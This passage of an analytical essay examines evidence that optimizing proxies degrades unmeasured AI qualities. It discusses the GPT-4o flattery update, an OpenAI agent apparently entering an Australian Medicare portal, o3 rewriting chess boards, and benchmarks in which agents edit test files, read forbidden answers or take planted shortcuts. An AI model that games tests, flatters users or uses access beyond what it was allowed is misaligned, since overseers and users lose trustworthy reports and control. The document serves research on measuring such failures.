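- 66.7% is the share of all "goblin" mentions that occurred in those replies. Together these two figures imply that a Nerdy reply contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblins as any other reply.
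- 76.2% describes the reward and not the replies. OpenAI compared outputs for the same problem with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for being Nerdy tended to score the outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher.

Comparing answers to the same problem rules out the possibility that some problems call for more goblins. But it didn't explain why a third of the mentions came from replies without the Nerdy personality, to which the reward had never applied. OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that their use rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because developers reuse a model's replies as examples for later training. A reward makes a tic more common, some of the replies containing it become training examples, and the model then produces it more readily. A search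 of the examples prepared for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. That model never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used words like "goblin" more than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction telling it not to bring up such creatures. The delay in months understates the harm, because the defect carried over into the next model. Mentioning goblins is a minor defect, but if the defect had been a loss of candour, the developer would have had to retrain the new model or hope that an instruction could cover up the problem.

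Outsiders may also have influenced when the explanation came out. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted the instruction on April 28, and OpenAI published its account the next day. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* suggests that public talk about the creatures prompted the account, though OpenAI might have published it anyway. Users had also complained publicly in the GPT-4o case, so both of these unusually detailed accounts concern problems that people outside the company could already see. Neither account shows how often developers find a problem that only they can see, or what they do then.

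### Why gradual changes escape notice

| | GPT-4o update | Goblins |
|---|---|---|
| How the change came | In one release | Over several releases |
| Onset | April 24, 2025 | By the launch of GPT-5.1, perhaps earlier |
| Notice | By April 27 | November 2025 |
| Cause found | Provisionally, by May 2 | After the launch of GPT-5.4 |
| Detailed public account | May 2, 2025 | April 29, 2026 |

OpenAI caught the abrupt change in days but took months to trace the gradual one. Two cases can't prove that gradualness caused the delay. Flattery annoyed people and raised safety concerns, whereas OpenAI considered a single "little goblin" harmless or even charming, so it had much less reason to hurry. The GPT-4o case allows a fairer comparison because the company, the product and the quality were the same throughout. Users protested the big step in April far more than any of the smaller steps before it.

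The usual way of testing updates makes this pattern likely. Suppose a company releases five updates in a row, each of which makes its assistant 3 points less candid on a 100-point scale. Before each launch, the company compares the candidate with the version then in use and stops the launch if candour has dropped by 5 points or more. All five updates pass, and candour ends up 15 points lower, although the company would have stopped a single update with the same total effect. This happens because each launch resets the baseline, so no test compares the fifth update with the version from before the first. The numbers are invented, and the example is generous in assuming that the company measures candour at all.

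Some problems are discovered only because of an unrelated alarm. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal on June 19, 2026 (Australian time). OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by August 12, during a review of old runs, and emailed the responsible agency on September 10. Nobody has established a link to proxy optimization, so the case illustrates only delay. Detection took up to eight weeks, and disclosure took at least four more. OpenAI attributed the delay in disclosure to "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

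### Why recent systems look cleaner

Delays distort the record in a way that simple arithmetic can describe. Call a release flawed if optimization has degraded some quality in it, and let m be the mean number of months before the public learns of the flaw. This covers the whole wait, including the time a company takes to disclose what it has found. Suppose that an undiscovered flaw has the same chance of coming to light in every month, however old it is. The delays then follow an exponential distribution, and the chance that the public already knows about a flaw in a release that is a months old is

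1 − exp(−a/m).

Suppose also that developers put out flawed releases at a steady rate over the last T months. Averaging the chance over all ages from 0 to T gives the share of flaws found so far:

share found = 1 − (m/T)(1 − exp(−T/m)).

Take a mean delay of six months, a figure chosen only for illustration. Over the last 24 months the share found is about 75%. For releases from the latest six months alone it is about 37%. With 100 flawed releases in every half-year, the record would look like this:

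| Time of release | Flawed releases | Flaws known today |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 24 months ago | 100 | 97 |
| 12 to 18 months ago | 100 | 91 |
| 6 to 12 months ago | 100 | 77 |
| Latest 6 months | 100 | 37 |

The number of flawed releases has not fallen, but the last column makes it look as if developers more than halved it in the latest half-year. The newest releases look cleaner because people have had less time to find what is wrong with them. A longer delay makes the apparent drop larger. With a mean delay of twelve months, the share found is 57% over two years and 21% for the latest six months.

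The average delay among known cases is shorter than the true mean, because slow-surfacing flaws in recent releases haven't been found yet. A release that is two months old can't have added a ten-month delay to the record. In the example, the known flaws from all 24 months took an average of 4.2 months to surface, although the true mean is six. For known flaws in the latest six months' releases, the average is only 1.7 months. A researcher who put 4.2 into the formula would conclude that 17% of all flaws were still hidden, when the correct figure is 25%. The delay of three days for the GPT-4o update, and even the delay of months for the goblins, therefore probably understate the typical lag.

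The known cases also misrepresent what kinds of losses occur. Suppose that half of all flaws are abrupt and found after a mean delay of one month, and half are gradual and found after a mean of eleven, which keeps the overall mean at six. Among releases from the latest six months, 78% of the flaws already known would be abrupt. Anyone judging from these would think that losses usually arrive suddenly and that users soon catch them. If abrupt losses tend to be larger, that person would probably also overestimate how severe losses typically are.

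Late detection also affects how reassuring it is when a particular system has no known flaw. Suppose that half of all releases are flawed, and return to a single mean delay of six months before a flaw is found. For a release from 18 to 24 months ago, a clean record lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to 3%. For one from the latest half-year, it lowers the chance only to 39%. This argument is therefore a reason to discount recent clean records, but not to ignore clean records altogether, and it loses its force as systems age and people keep using them.

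### Losses that nobody finds

The calculation's weakest point is probably its assumption that every flaw surfaces eventually. Attention is greatest just after a launch, when users can still compare the new version with the old one. Later they get used to the new version, and once the developer retires it, hardly anyone has a reason to look for flaws. Simulating deployment before launch might catch some losses earlier, but only those somebody thinks to look for.

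Tests run long after a model's launch may not show how it behaved at launch. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares tests of two OpenAI models in early October 2025 with results from SpiralBench, an existing test of how chatbots respond to delusional users, obtained in mid-August, shortly after GPT-5 launched. GPT-4o's rates of good and bad behaviour were roughly the same both times. GPT-5's rates had completely reversed, although it was reached through the same developer interface. OpenAI may have changed the model in between, or the tests may have differed in a way that affected only GPT-5. In either case, a researcher who first became suspicious in October couldn't assume that the October results described the model as launched.

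If a share q of flaws never comes to light, the share found is multiplied by 1 − q. With q at 30%, the 75% and 37% in the example become 53% and 26%. Researchers can't estimate q from the dates of known cases, because a flaw that never surfaces contributes no date. As long as the flaws that do surface have the same mean delay, the known delays follow the same pattern whether q is zero or 90%. To estimate q, researchers would have to pick systems without regard to complaints and search them for losses.

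## The view that the record exaggerates because cases are selected and lack baselines

People who think the record exaggerates losses point to the same gaps as people who think it undercounts them. Nobody knows how many systems the known cases came from, and few cases have a control. Those who suspect exaggeration add that people share cases because they are striking. The cases that reach the public therefore probably look worse than the rest, and some may not be losses at all.

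### What went wrong in ape-language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, make a detailed complaint of this kind about research on AI scheming. They compare that research with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a young chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her American Sign Language. Within a few years she used 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". This became famous as an invented compound word, although she may have named the water and then the bird. Her 132 signs can form more than 17,000 ordered pairs, and an ape that signs all day will produce some that happen to fit. The researchers wrote down the feats that impressed them most and didn't work out how many to expect by chance.

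Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, at first hoped that a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees in Africa. He recorded every interaction between Nim and the trainers, and counted the signs. The recordings showed that the trainers had been giving Nim cues without realizing it. A horse called Clever Hans had seemed to do arithmetic because his trainer unknowingly signalled when to stop stamping. Terrace also proposed that Nim had learned to keep signing the names of things he liked until somebody handed them over. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long but used only five different signs (give, orange, me, eat and you). After Terrace published his results in 1979, funding for this research collapsed.

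Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in work on scheming. A much-repeated story is that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and lied to him about being blind. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model couldn't. In a study of models that cheat at chess, the definition of a "hack" included merely unexpected moves, which could just be bad moves. (They accept the study's claim about OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.)

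They also criticize studies that have no control condition and report, in effect, that models sometimes fall short of perfect behaviour. They write that "perfect behaviour is not an adequate null hypothesis", because quirks in the inputs and randomness in the outputs will make any model fall short occasionally. A null hypothesis is the default explanation that a study has to rule out, and it should describe what an ordinary system would do.

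### From scheming to unmeasured qualities

Summerfield and colleagues accept that proxies can be gamed. They cite a "large literature" on specification gaming and treat it as one reason scheming is possible in principle. Anyone who uses their criticisms against the claim about unmeasured qualities therefore has to show that the criticisms apply to it.

Some criticisms of scheming research don't apply to the evidence that optimization degrades unmeasured qualities. The critics object to words such as "pretending", which attribute beliefs and intentions to a model, but an assistant that stops pointing out flaws in business plans has become less candid whether or not it intends anything. They also find the theory behind scheming research unclear, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem states the conditions under which an omitted quality must fall.

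The criticisms of anecdotes and missing controls also apply here, because they concern inferring a general tendency from a few cases, whatever the behaviour is. Suppose an assistant tuned on thumbs-up ratings misses the flaw in 30 of 100 flawed business plans (the numbers here are invented). That is 30 points worse than a perfect assistant. But if the untuned version misses 28, tuning made it two points worse, and if the untuned version misses 35, tuning helped. People who share a screenshot of a flattering reply are usually comparing it with what an honest friend would have said, which again measures the assistant against perfect behaviour.

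Like Nim's trainers, someone who suspects an assistant of flattery may prompt the behavior himself. If he describes his plan in a way that invites flattery, he can't tell how much of the praise comes from his own wording. Giving the same description to the untuned version of the assistant would show how much the wording contributes.

The history of ape language research is a reason to ask for full records, but we can't use it to predict what they will show. The apparent effect disappeared in Terrace's full record, whereas Meta's randomized comparison of its heart-tuned assistants confirmed that the tuning caused the extra goodbyes.

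### Selected examples persuade people who know about the selection

The selection of cases would matter less if readers discounted a list of AI failures because they knew it included only failures. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, tested whether people make this kind of adjustment in a setting unrelated to AI.

They recruited 1,650 people online and asked each to bet on one of two unnamed founders, a college graduate or a dropout. Participants won a dollar if their founder built a "unicorn", a start-up worth more than $1 billion. Before betting, one group saw five unicorns, each listed with a founder who had graduated. A second group saw the same five companies, each listed with a co-founder who had dropped out. A third group saw no examples. Every company had both a graduate and a dropout among its founders, so the first two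 groups differed only in which founders they saw and in a sentence saying that some people believed founders of that kind did better.

The participants then answered questions that made clear that the examples they had seen were one-sided and that opposite examples existed. They also had to acknowledge that the founders in the bet would come from a representative database. Following an analysis plan fixed in advance, the team excluded anyone who got these questions wrong, which left 1,317 people.

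| Examples shown | Participants | Bet on the graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 451 | 87% |
| None | 460 | 47% |
| Dropouts | 406 | 32% |

The groups that saw opposite examples differed by 55 percentage points, although everyone in the analysis had acknowledged that the examples were selected. Of those who saw graduates, 85% were at least "fairly confident" in their bet, as were 78% of those who saw dropouts. Many made up a cause to fit, for example that graduating takes persistence, or that dropouts are more creative.

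The bet probably overstates the change in belief, because a person who leans slightly one way has to bet as if he were certain. Lifchits and colleagues acknowledge this, and they don't claim that the result holds outside success stories. The participants also had little other information, whereas an AI researcher who reads a list of failures knows of many systems that work.

Evidence also suggests that people can correct for selection when they know exactly how it works. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, gave students a virtual urn of 100 red and blue balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red with equal probability. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls and showed the student every red one but only a tenth of the blue ones, and the student guessed how many balls in the urn were red. Students who knew this rule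 guessed 60 red balls 31.3% of the time, close to the one-third expected if every guess were right. Students who knew only that some draws were hidden guessed 60 in 53.1% of cases, and those who were told nothing about hidden draws did so in 56.6%. The vague warning therefore helped very little, and all three groups were about equally confident.

The rule in this experiment distorts the display so much that an urn with only 10 red balls will produce one that is about 53% red in the long run. People who read about AI incidents are like the students who got the vague warning. They know that striking failures are more likely to reach them than mild ones or qualities that held steady, but nobody can tell them whether the ratio is two to one or a thousand to one.

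### A test that contained only primes

Sometimes the selection happens within a test. In the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had deteriorated. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, seemed to confirm this. They compared frozen versions of the model from March and June on several tasks, including judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy on that task fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Confino's Fortune article (2023), *Over just a few months*, included the fall in its headline, but not the improvement of GPT-3.5, an older model, from 7.4% to 86.8% on the same questions.

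Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University reported in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers in the data were prime, so the right answer was always yes. They ran their own test on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version labeled almost every number prime, and the June version labeled almost every number composite. The March version often listed possible divisors and then ruled them all out without checking them. Narayanan and Kapoor inferred that GPT-4's guess had changed and that the model had never been able to identify primes.

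The effect of the choice of numbers is easy to calculate for two programs that only guess:

| Numbers in the test | Score if it always answers "prime" | Score if it always answers "composite" |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 100% | 0% |
| Half primes, half composites | 50% | 50% |
| Every whole number from 1,000 to 20,000 | 11% | 89% |

Switching from the first program to the second looks like a collapse in the top row and a great improvement in the bottom row. The bottom row uses the mix that would result from picking numbers at random from roughly the range the study used.

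Chen and colleagues later revised the study, and the Harvard Data Science Review published the revision in 2024. The revised test included composites, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in the March version to 51% in the June version, which is no better than a coin toss. That drop is still large, though only about a third of the original one. The March version did better than Narayanan and Kapoor's verdict would suggest, probably because they had left out the composites with a factor below 30, which are the easiest to recognize.

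Another task in the revised study, counting "happy numbers" (defined by repeatedly summing the squares of a number's digits), helps to explain what changed. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% in the June version. Without that request, accuracy rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%. The June version had apparently stopped working through the steps when asked to.

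The programming results also depended on how the answers were tested. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mostly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. After Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, the share that passed rose from 52% to 70%. The June version was therefore much worse for people who fed its answers straight into other software, but better for people who copied the code out of a chat window.

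Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour, and found no evidence that the capability had declined. They agree that a change in behaviour can harm users just as much. The claim about unmeasured qualities concerns behaviour, so the revised figures do describe a loss. But the figures don't support the claim that optimizing a proxy causes such losses, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed what it changed between March and June.

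### Declines that arise by chance

A well-made test can also show a decline where there is none, because every measurement varies a little by chance. Suppose that a team measures 20 qualities before and after an update that affected none of them. For each quality it reports a decline if the drop is so large that chance alone would produce one only 5% of the time. If the 20 measurements vary independently, the probability of at least one reported decline is

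1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The team will report two or more declines 26% of the time. If a hundred such teams each published only their declines, the public would read about declines in roughly 64 unharmed systems.

Real qualities rarely vary independently. If the assistant happens to write longer replies during the second test, its scores for thoroughness, politeness and candour may all shift together. This makes a false alarm less likely:

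| How the 20 measurements vary | Chance of at least one false decline |
|---|---|
| Independently | 64% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between every pair | 34% |
| Four groups of five, identical within each group | 19% |
| All identical | 5% |

(The second row assumes normally distributed errors.) The average number of false declines is one in every row, since 20 × 5% = 1. When measurements are correlated, a team will therefore see false declines less often, but more of them at once. A team that sees five qualities fall together may count them as five pieces of evidence when they are closer to one. Qualities that trade off against each other, such as brevity and thoroughness, can have the opposite effect. In the extreme case, where two false declines never occur together, the team will find exactly one every time.

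Using 20 favors the team, because it assumes that somebody listed the qualities beforehand. A person who reads through replies looking for anything odd is checking an indefinite number of qualities, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate. The Meta team found the goodbyes in roughly this way.

But chance is a poor explanation for that finding. A larger sample doesn't change the 5% rate, which the team chooses, but it makes the false declines very small. If the Meta team counted goodbyes across all of its million or more prompts per version, chance would seldom move a rate of about 1% by more than 0.03 percentage points. The increase was more than forty times that. The argument from chance is much stronger against small tests, such as one that runs 100 questions once before an update and once after it.

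### What a control run can reveal

Even when a change is too large to be due to chance, the proxy may not have caused it, because training can have effects that don't depend on the proxy. In *Spurious Rewards*, for example, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models in mathematics with a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards each answer with 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.

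Training with correct rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematical model, by 29.1 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Random rewards still raised it by 21.4 points. Without the random-reward run, readers would have credited all 29.1 points to the correct rewards, but only the 7.7-point difference clearly depends on them.

Shao and colleagues' explanation is that the training method limits how far one update can change the model, and that this limit favours habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math already tended to reason by writing computer code without running it, and this habit was correlated with good answers. After training on spurious rewards, the share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90%. Models from other families, such as Llama3 and OLMo2, often gained nothing from the same training.

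This experiment is about a measured score that went up, so it isn't evidence for or against losses in unmeasured qualities. What carries over is the method. Say that a company tunes its assistant on thumbs-up and finds that candour has dropped by 10 points compared with the untuned version. It could repeat the training with the same conversations and random thumbs. If candour drops by 8 points there too, most of the loss comes from the additional training and little of it from users' liking for praise. The users have lost 10 points either way. But a better proxy would not bring the 8 points back, and the case is weak evidence that pushing on a proxy was to blame. (Meta's zero-weight version partly served this purpose.)

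Later work has challenged the result in several ways. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had already seen the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after Qwen, neither model completed any problem word for word. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. On these, only correct rewards steadily improved performance, and random rewards made training unstable. Random rewards may therefore have helped Qwen recall answers rather than work them out.

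Baselines can also be wrong. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on this kind of training, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most understated the model's score before training. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the original did when properly tested. Wu and colleagues found that much of Qwen's apparent gain came from adapting to the test's format, since the untrained model already scored far better without the chat template. A baseline that is too low exaggerates gains. For a quality such as candour, it would hide losses, while a baseline that is too high would show losses that had not happened.

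Memorization doesn't seem to be the full explanation, however. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts that contained a mathematical instruction followed by meaningless random text. Its accuracy on separate test questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the debate, considers the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and training settings. None of the explanations supports the original reading that correct rewards alone produced the 29.1 points, and it took a run with random rewards to expose the problem.

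### What a missing baseline leaves standing

A defender of the documented cases can accept nearly all of this and still object to the conclusion. Without a baseline, we can't tell how large the loss was or whether there was one, but that doesn't make the case false. If nobody had tested the untuned version of the assistant that missed the flaw in 30 of 100 business plans, that version could have missed anywhere from none to all of them. Tuning could therefore have added up to 30 misses or removed up to 70. A sceptic who concludes from the missing baseline that the tuning did no harm is guessing just as much as someone who reports a loss of 30 points.

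The GPT-4 dispute is a good warning against that mistake. People who dismissed the 95-point drop as misleading were right that the test was flawed, but the researchers still found a 33-point drop when they used a better test.

Selection doesn't make cases false either. The founders in the betting experiment really had built unicorns, and the participants' only mistake was to treat five of them as typical of founders in general. Evan Hubinger's defence of anecdotes as existence proofs holds for the same reason. Some cases, like GenProg's sorting program, also have an obvious baseline.

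Another reply is that the stakes are too high to wait for controls. Summerfield and colleagues concede that AI advances quickly and that researchers may sometimes have to publish before they have run every control. But they argue that a worse possible outcome doesn't justify accepting weaker evidence, because lowering the standard invites groupthink and can make a field lose its credibility. Their position still allows researchers to check early for a disastrous loss, as long as nobody overstates the evidence for it.

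The sceptical arguments show how the record could exaggerate. Showing that it does would require a count of the systems in which nothing went wrong, which neither side has. Sceptics may also disagree less than they appear to with those who think the record undercounts. If striking losses become public and mild ones go unnoticed, degradation could be more common than the record suggests, but milder on average.

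## How common degradation is when every trial is counted

Some research groups have counted every trial, including those in which nothing went wrong. They report degradation rates from under 1% to over 80%. Most of that spread comes from differences in what they counted, so each rate is hard to interpret without a description of its trials.

### Thirty thousand random proxies

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, made the largest count, using small artificial problems. Each problem is a Markov decision process. An agent is in one of a finite number of states, picks an action, moves to another state (sometimes partly by chance) and collects a reward that depends on where it lands. Some problems were grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, a few of them with a cliff along one edge. Others were branching trees, or sets of up to 512 states with random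 connections. For each problem the team did the following:

1. Draw two reward functions at random, R₀ and R₁, and set between 10% and 90% of their values to zero. R₀ is the true reward, standing for what people want.
2. Blend the two into ten proxies, Rₜ = (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁, with t between 0 and 1. A small t gives a proxy close to the true reward.
3. Optimize each proxy at 27 strengths, from nearly random behaviour to nearly the best possible score, and record the true reward at each strength.

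An algorithm computed the agents' behaviour from a complete description of the problem. The agents didn't learn by trial and error, so bad luck in training can't explain the results.

The experiment produced 30,400 data points, and in 19.3% of them the true reward rose and then fell as the optimization got stronger. The data points are not all independent, because each random pair of rewards supplied ten proxies and the team optimized every proxy by two methods. The counts in the appendix imply about 1,520 pairs.

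To measure a fall, the team first rescaled the true reward so that the worst possible behaviour scores 0 and the best scores 1. Write J(λ) for the true reward at optimization strength λ, where λ = 0 is random behaviour and λ = 1 is full optimization. The normalised drop height is then

NDH = J(1) − max J(λ),

where the maximum is over all strengths from 0 to 1. Take an agent with these invented scores:

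| Optimization strength | None | Low | Medium | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Its NDH is 0.74 − 0.80 = −0.06. The last value cannot exceed the highest, so NDH is always zero or negative. But Karwowski and colleagues write that a drop occurs when "NDH > 0", so they must mean the size of the drop, here 0.06.

### What the 19.3% includes

Any drop counts, however small. Drop sizes roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are much more common than large ones, so the reported rate depends heavily on the minimum size counted. If the average drop were 0.05 (an invented figure), only e⁻² of the drops, or about 14%, would exceed 0.1, and a researcher who ignored anything smaller would report a rate of 2.6% instead of 19.3%.

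NDH also uses a different baseline from degradation. It compares full optimization with the best point along the way, whereas degradation is a shortfall against no optimization. The agent in the table has a drop of 0.06 but still ends up 0.34 better off than with no optimization.

In another respect, the 19.3% may be too low. It counts falls in the true reward, which adds up everything people want, so it misses cases where one quality falls while the total rises. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of a content recommender, for example, diversity falls from the first step, although utility rises at first.

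### Why some proxies fail and others don't

Karwowski and colleagues also explain the drops geometrically. They describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. Each possible behaviour is then a point in a many-dimensional space, and together the points fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and an agent's total reward depends on how far along that direction its point lies.

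Optimizing the proxy first moves the point in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Eventually the point reaches a face of the solid and can't go further that way, so it turns and slides along the face. The new direction still raises the proxy, but it may lower the true reward, depending on how the face is tilted and on the angle between the two rewards. When that angle is small, few faces can turn the path in a direction that lowers the true reward.

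The experiments are consistent with this account, since drops tended to be larger when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was wider. The number of states had no clear effect on the size of the drops.

Developers can also use the angle to prevent drops. If they know an upper limit on it, the team's stopping rule halts the optimization before any true reward within that limit could start to fall. The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the kind of problem. Only about one run in five had a drop, and the rule halted many runs that would have kept improving.

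### Random proxies and proxies built to fail

The 19.3% rate is for randomly generated problems and rewards, in a mix that the team chose. About a third of the data points come from the problems with random connections. A different mix, or more proxies at wide angles, would have given a different rate.

Designers look for measures that track what they want, so real proxies should be better than random ones. But a real goal has far more parts than a reward on a small grid, and a language model has far more ways to raise its score than an agent on that grid. I don't know how to tell from the grid results which of these differences matters more.

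Researchers who build proxies by hand get much higher rates. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built proxies for several environments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), and according to Karwowski and colleagues, most of those proxies led to reward hacking. Pan's team wanted to study what happens when a proxy is wrong, so it built proxies that were wrong in plausible ways. A high failure rate among them is therefore unsurprising and doesn't contradict the lower rates.

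### Benchmarks that plant a shortcut

Recent benchmarks for reward hacking in language models also count every trial. In Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BaitBench*, the trials are small data-analysis tasks given to seven AI agents. An agent receives training data and a public test set, and tries to predict the test answers as accurately as it can. Each task contains a planted shortcut that raises the public score but doesn't work on a third set of data, which the agent never sees. There are three families of tasks:

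- **Entity overlap.** Each row carries the identifier of a source, such as a user or device, and the same sources appear in the training and public test data. The agent can look up a source's past values instead of predicting from the other columns. The hidden data has new sources.
- **Near-duplicates.** Each public test row has near-copies in the training data with exactly the same answer. The hidden data has no such copies.
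- **No signal.** Every answer is a coin flip, so an honest agent can't expect to beat 50%.

Two language models judged each run, and 57.1% of their decisions were that the agent had hacked the task. This figure is the average of the rates for three task families, which were 82.5% for entity overlap, 72.5% for near-duplicates and 16.3% for no signal. It would be 77.5% without the no-signal family and 47% with a second family that had a similarly low rate, so it depends on the choice of tasks as much as on the agents.

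The rate also depends on the judges' instructions. In the no-signal tasks, agents often read the test answers, which the rules forbade. The judges were told to count this as reward hacking only if the final solution relied on it, so a stricter definition would have raised the 16.3%. For entity overlap, the definition may be too strict. Looking up a user's past values is a sensible method if the same users will come back, and in half of the runs the prompt didn't warn against it. But adding a warning lowered the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%, so unclear instructions can't be the main explanation.

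Runs without experiments lower an agent's rate, so an inactive agent can look honest. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate of the seven, 20.8%, but it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. In the other 79, the rate was 46.8%.

Prasad and colleagues report that they first ran several agents on an existing set-up for automated research, in which the agent improves the training of a small language model. None of those runs showed any cheating, even after the team added pressure and impossible targets. Partly for that reason, the team moved to smaller tasks with fewer legitimate ways to keep making progress, and the 57.1% comes from those tasks. This is a sensible way to build a benchmark, since nobody can test a remedy on a problem that never appears, but it means the result can't be read as a typical rate.

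### Lower rates on other tasks

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) found much less hacking on 154 hard programming-contest problems. The agents could see most of the tests and could cheat by writing the expected answers into the program or editing the test files. On the 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex cheated once (0.7%), Google's Gemini CLI once (0.7%) and Anthropic's Claude Code three times (2.1%).

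The other nine problems had faulty tests, some of which rejected correct answers. The three agents cheated on four, two and three of these problems respectively. Codex's rate rose from 0.7% to 44%, though with only nine problems the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 79%. Some of these problems were almost impossible to pass without cheating.

Claude Code's rate also depends on whether heuristic solutions count as reward hacking. Gabor and colleagues use "heuristic solution" for one that handles many cases without solving the problem in general. Claude Code submitted such solutions in a further 20.7% of the sound problems, and they don't count these as reward hacking. Including them would raise the rate from 2.1% to 22.8%.

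The second decision is which submissions to include in the denominator. Claude Code passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one in 4.2% of all its submissions. A third of these cases turned out to be honest mistakes. Together, the cases make up 8.7% of the submissions that passed the visible tests. Anthropic has published a figure of 5% for the same model on its own tasks, but Gabor and colleagues couldn't tell which denominator Anthropic had used.

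In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) used text games such as Wordle and Battleship as trials. They added a simulated file system to each game and hid something tempting in it, such as the solution or the opponent's instructions. Software recorded whether the model used it, which avoids errors by a judge. Across 12 models, the average rate was 17.2%, ranging from 3.8% for tampering with an opponent's instructions to 34.8% for exploiting a bug in the game.

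Each trial here is a session of three games, and it counts as hacked if the model hacks any of them. A hacked session could therefore contain one, two or three hacked games, so the average rate per game is between 5.7% and 17.2%. The automatic check also doesn't distinguish cheating from curiosity, because it counts a game as hacked whenever the model opens the file with the solution, whatever the model does next. Roth and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that a model that has hacked one game nearly always hacks again, which makes accident an unlikely explanation for most cases.

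Four models appear both in this study and in BaitBench:

| Model | BaitBench | Hack-Verifiable Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 19.0% |

Claude Sonnet has the highest rate of the four in one column and nearly the lowest in the other. A model's rate of reward hacking seems to vary from task to task.

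### Why bait doesn't give a natural rate

When researchers plant a shortcut, they measure how often an agent takes one that is there. How often the agent cheats in ordinary work also depends on how often ordinary work offers such a shortcut:

natural rate = share of tasks with a shortcut × share of those in which the agent takes it.

If an agent takes 57% of the shortcuts it meets, it cheats in about 0.6% of its tasks when 1% of them offer a shortcut, and in about 17% when 30% do. The benchmarks don't estimate how often tasks offer shortcuts, because the researchers put one in every task. The share of shortcuts that agents take also varies. Roth and colleagues found that most models hacked more as the games got harder, so a benchmark of hard tasks will overstate the rate for easy ones.

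Counts on tasks without planted opportunities to cheat come closer to a natural rate. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, found reward hacking in 18 of 789 runs (2.3%) by GPT-5 on software and research tasks. It found a rate of 30% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on one set of research tasks. Both rates still come from test suites, and they may differ because of the tasks as well as the models.

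### Reward hacking and lost quality are different counts

These percentages shouldn't be combined into a single prevalence of degradation, because reward hacking and loss of quality can each occur without the other. In one EvilGenie run, Gemini edited the test script, which counts as a hack, but then submitted a program that passed the original tests. An assistant trained on thumbs-up ratings can become less candid without tampering with a test or exploiting a bug in any particular conversation.

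The three benchmarks also can't show whether training degraded behavior, because they tested finished models without testing them before the training that might have taught them to cheat. A rate of 57.1% could reflect a habit that training on scores created or one that it reduced from an even higher level.

In their survey of evaluation failures, Ulurmak and Kurban likewise don't pool different kinds of outcomes, and they avoid comparing numbers across studies when differences in method mean that the numbers measure different things. An average of 19.3%, 57.1% and 17.2% would describe a nonexistent mixture of grid problems, data tasks and word games.

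### Code that passes its tests

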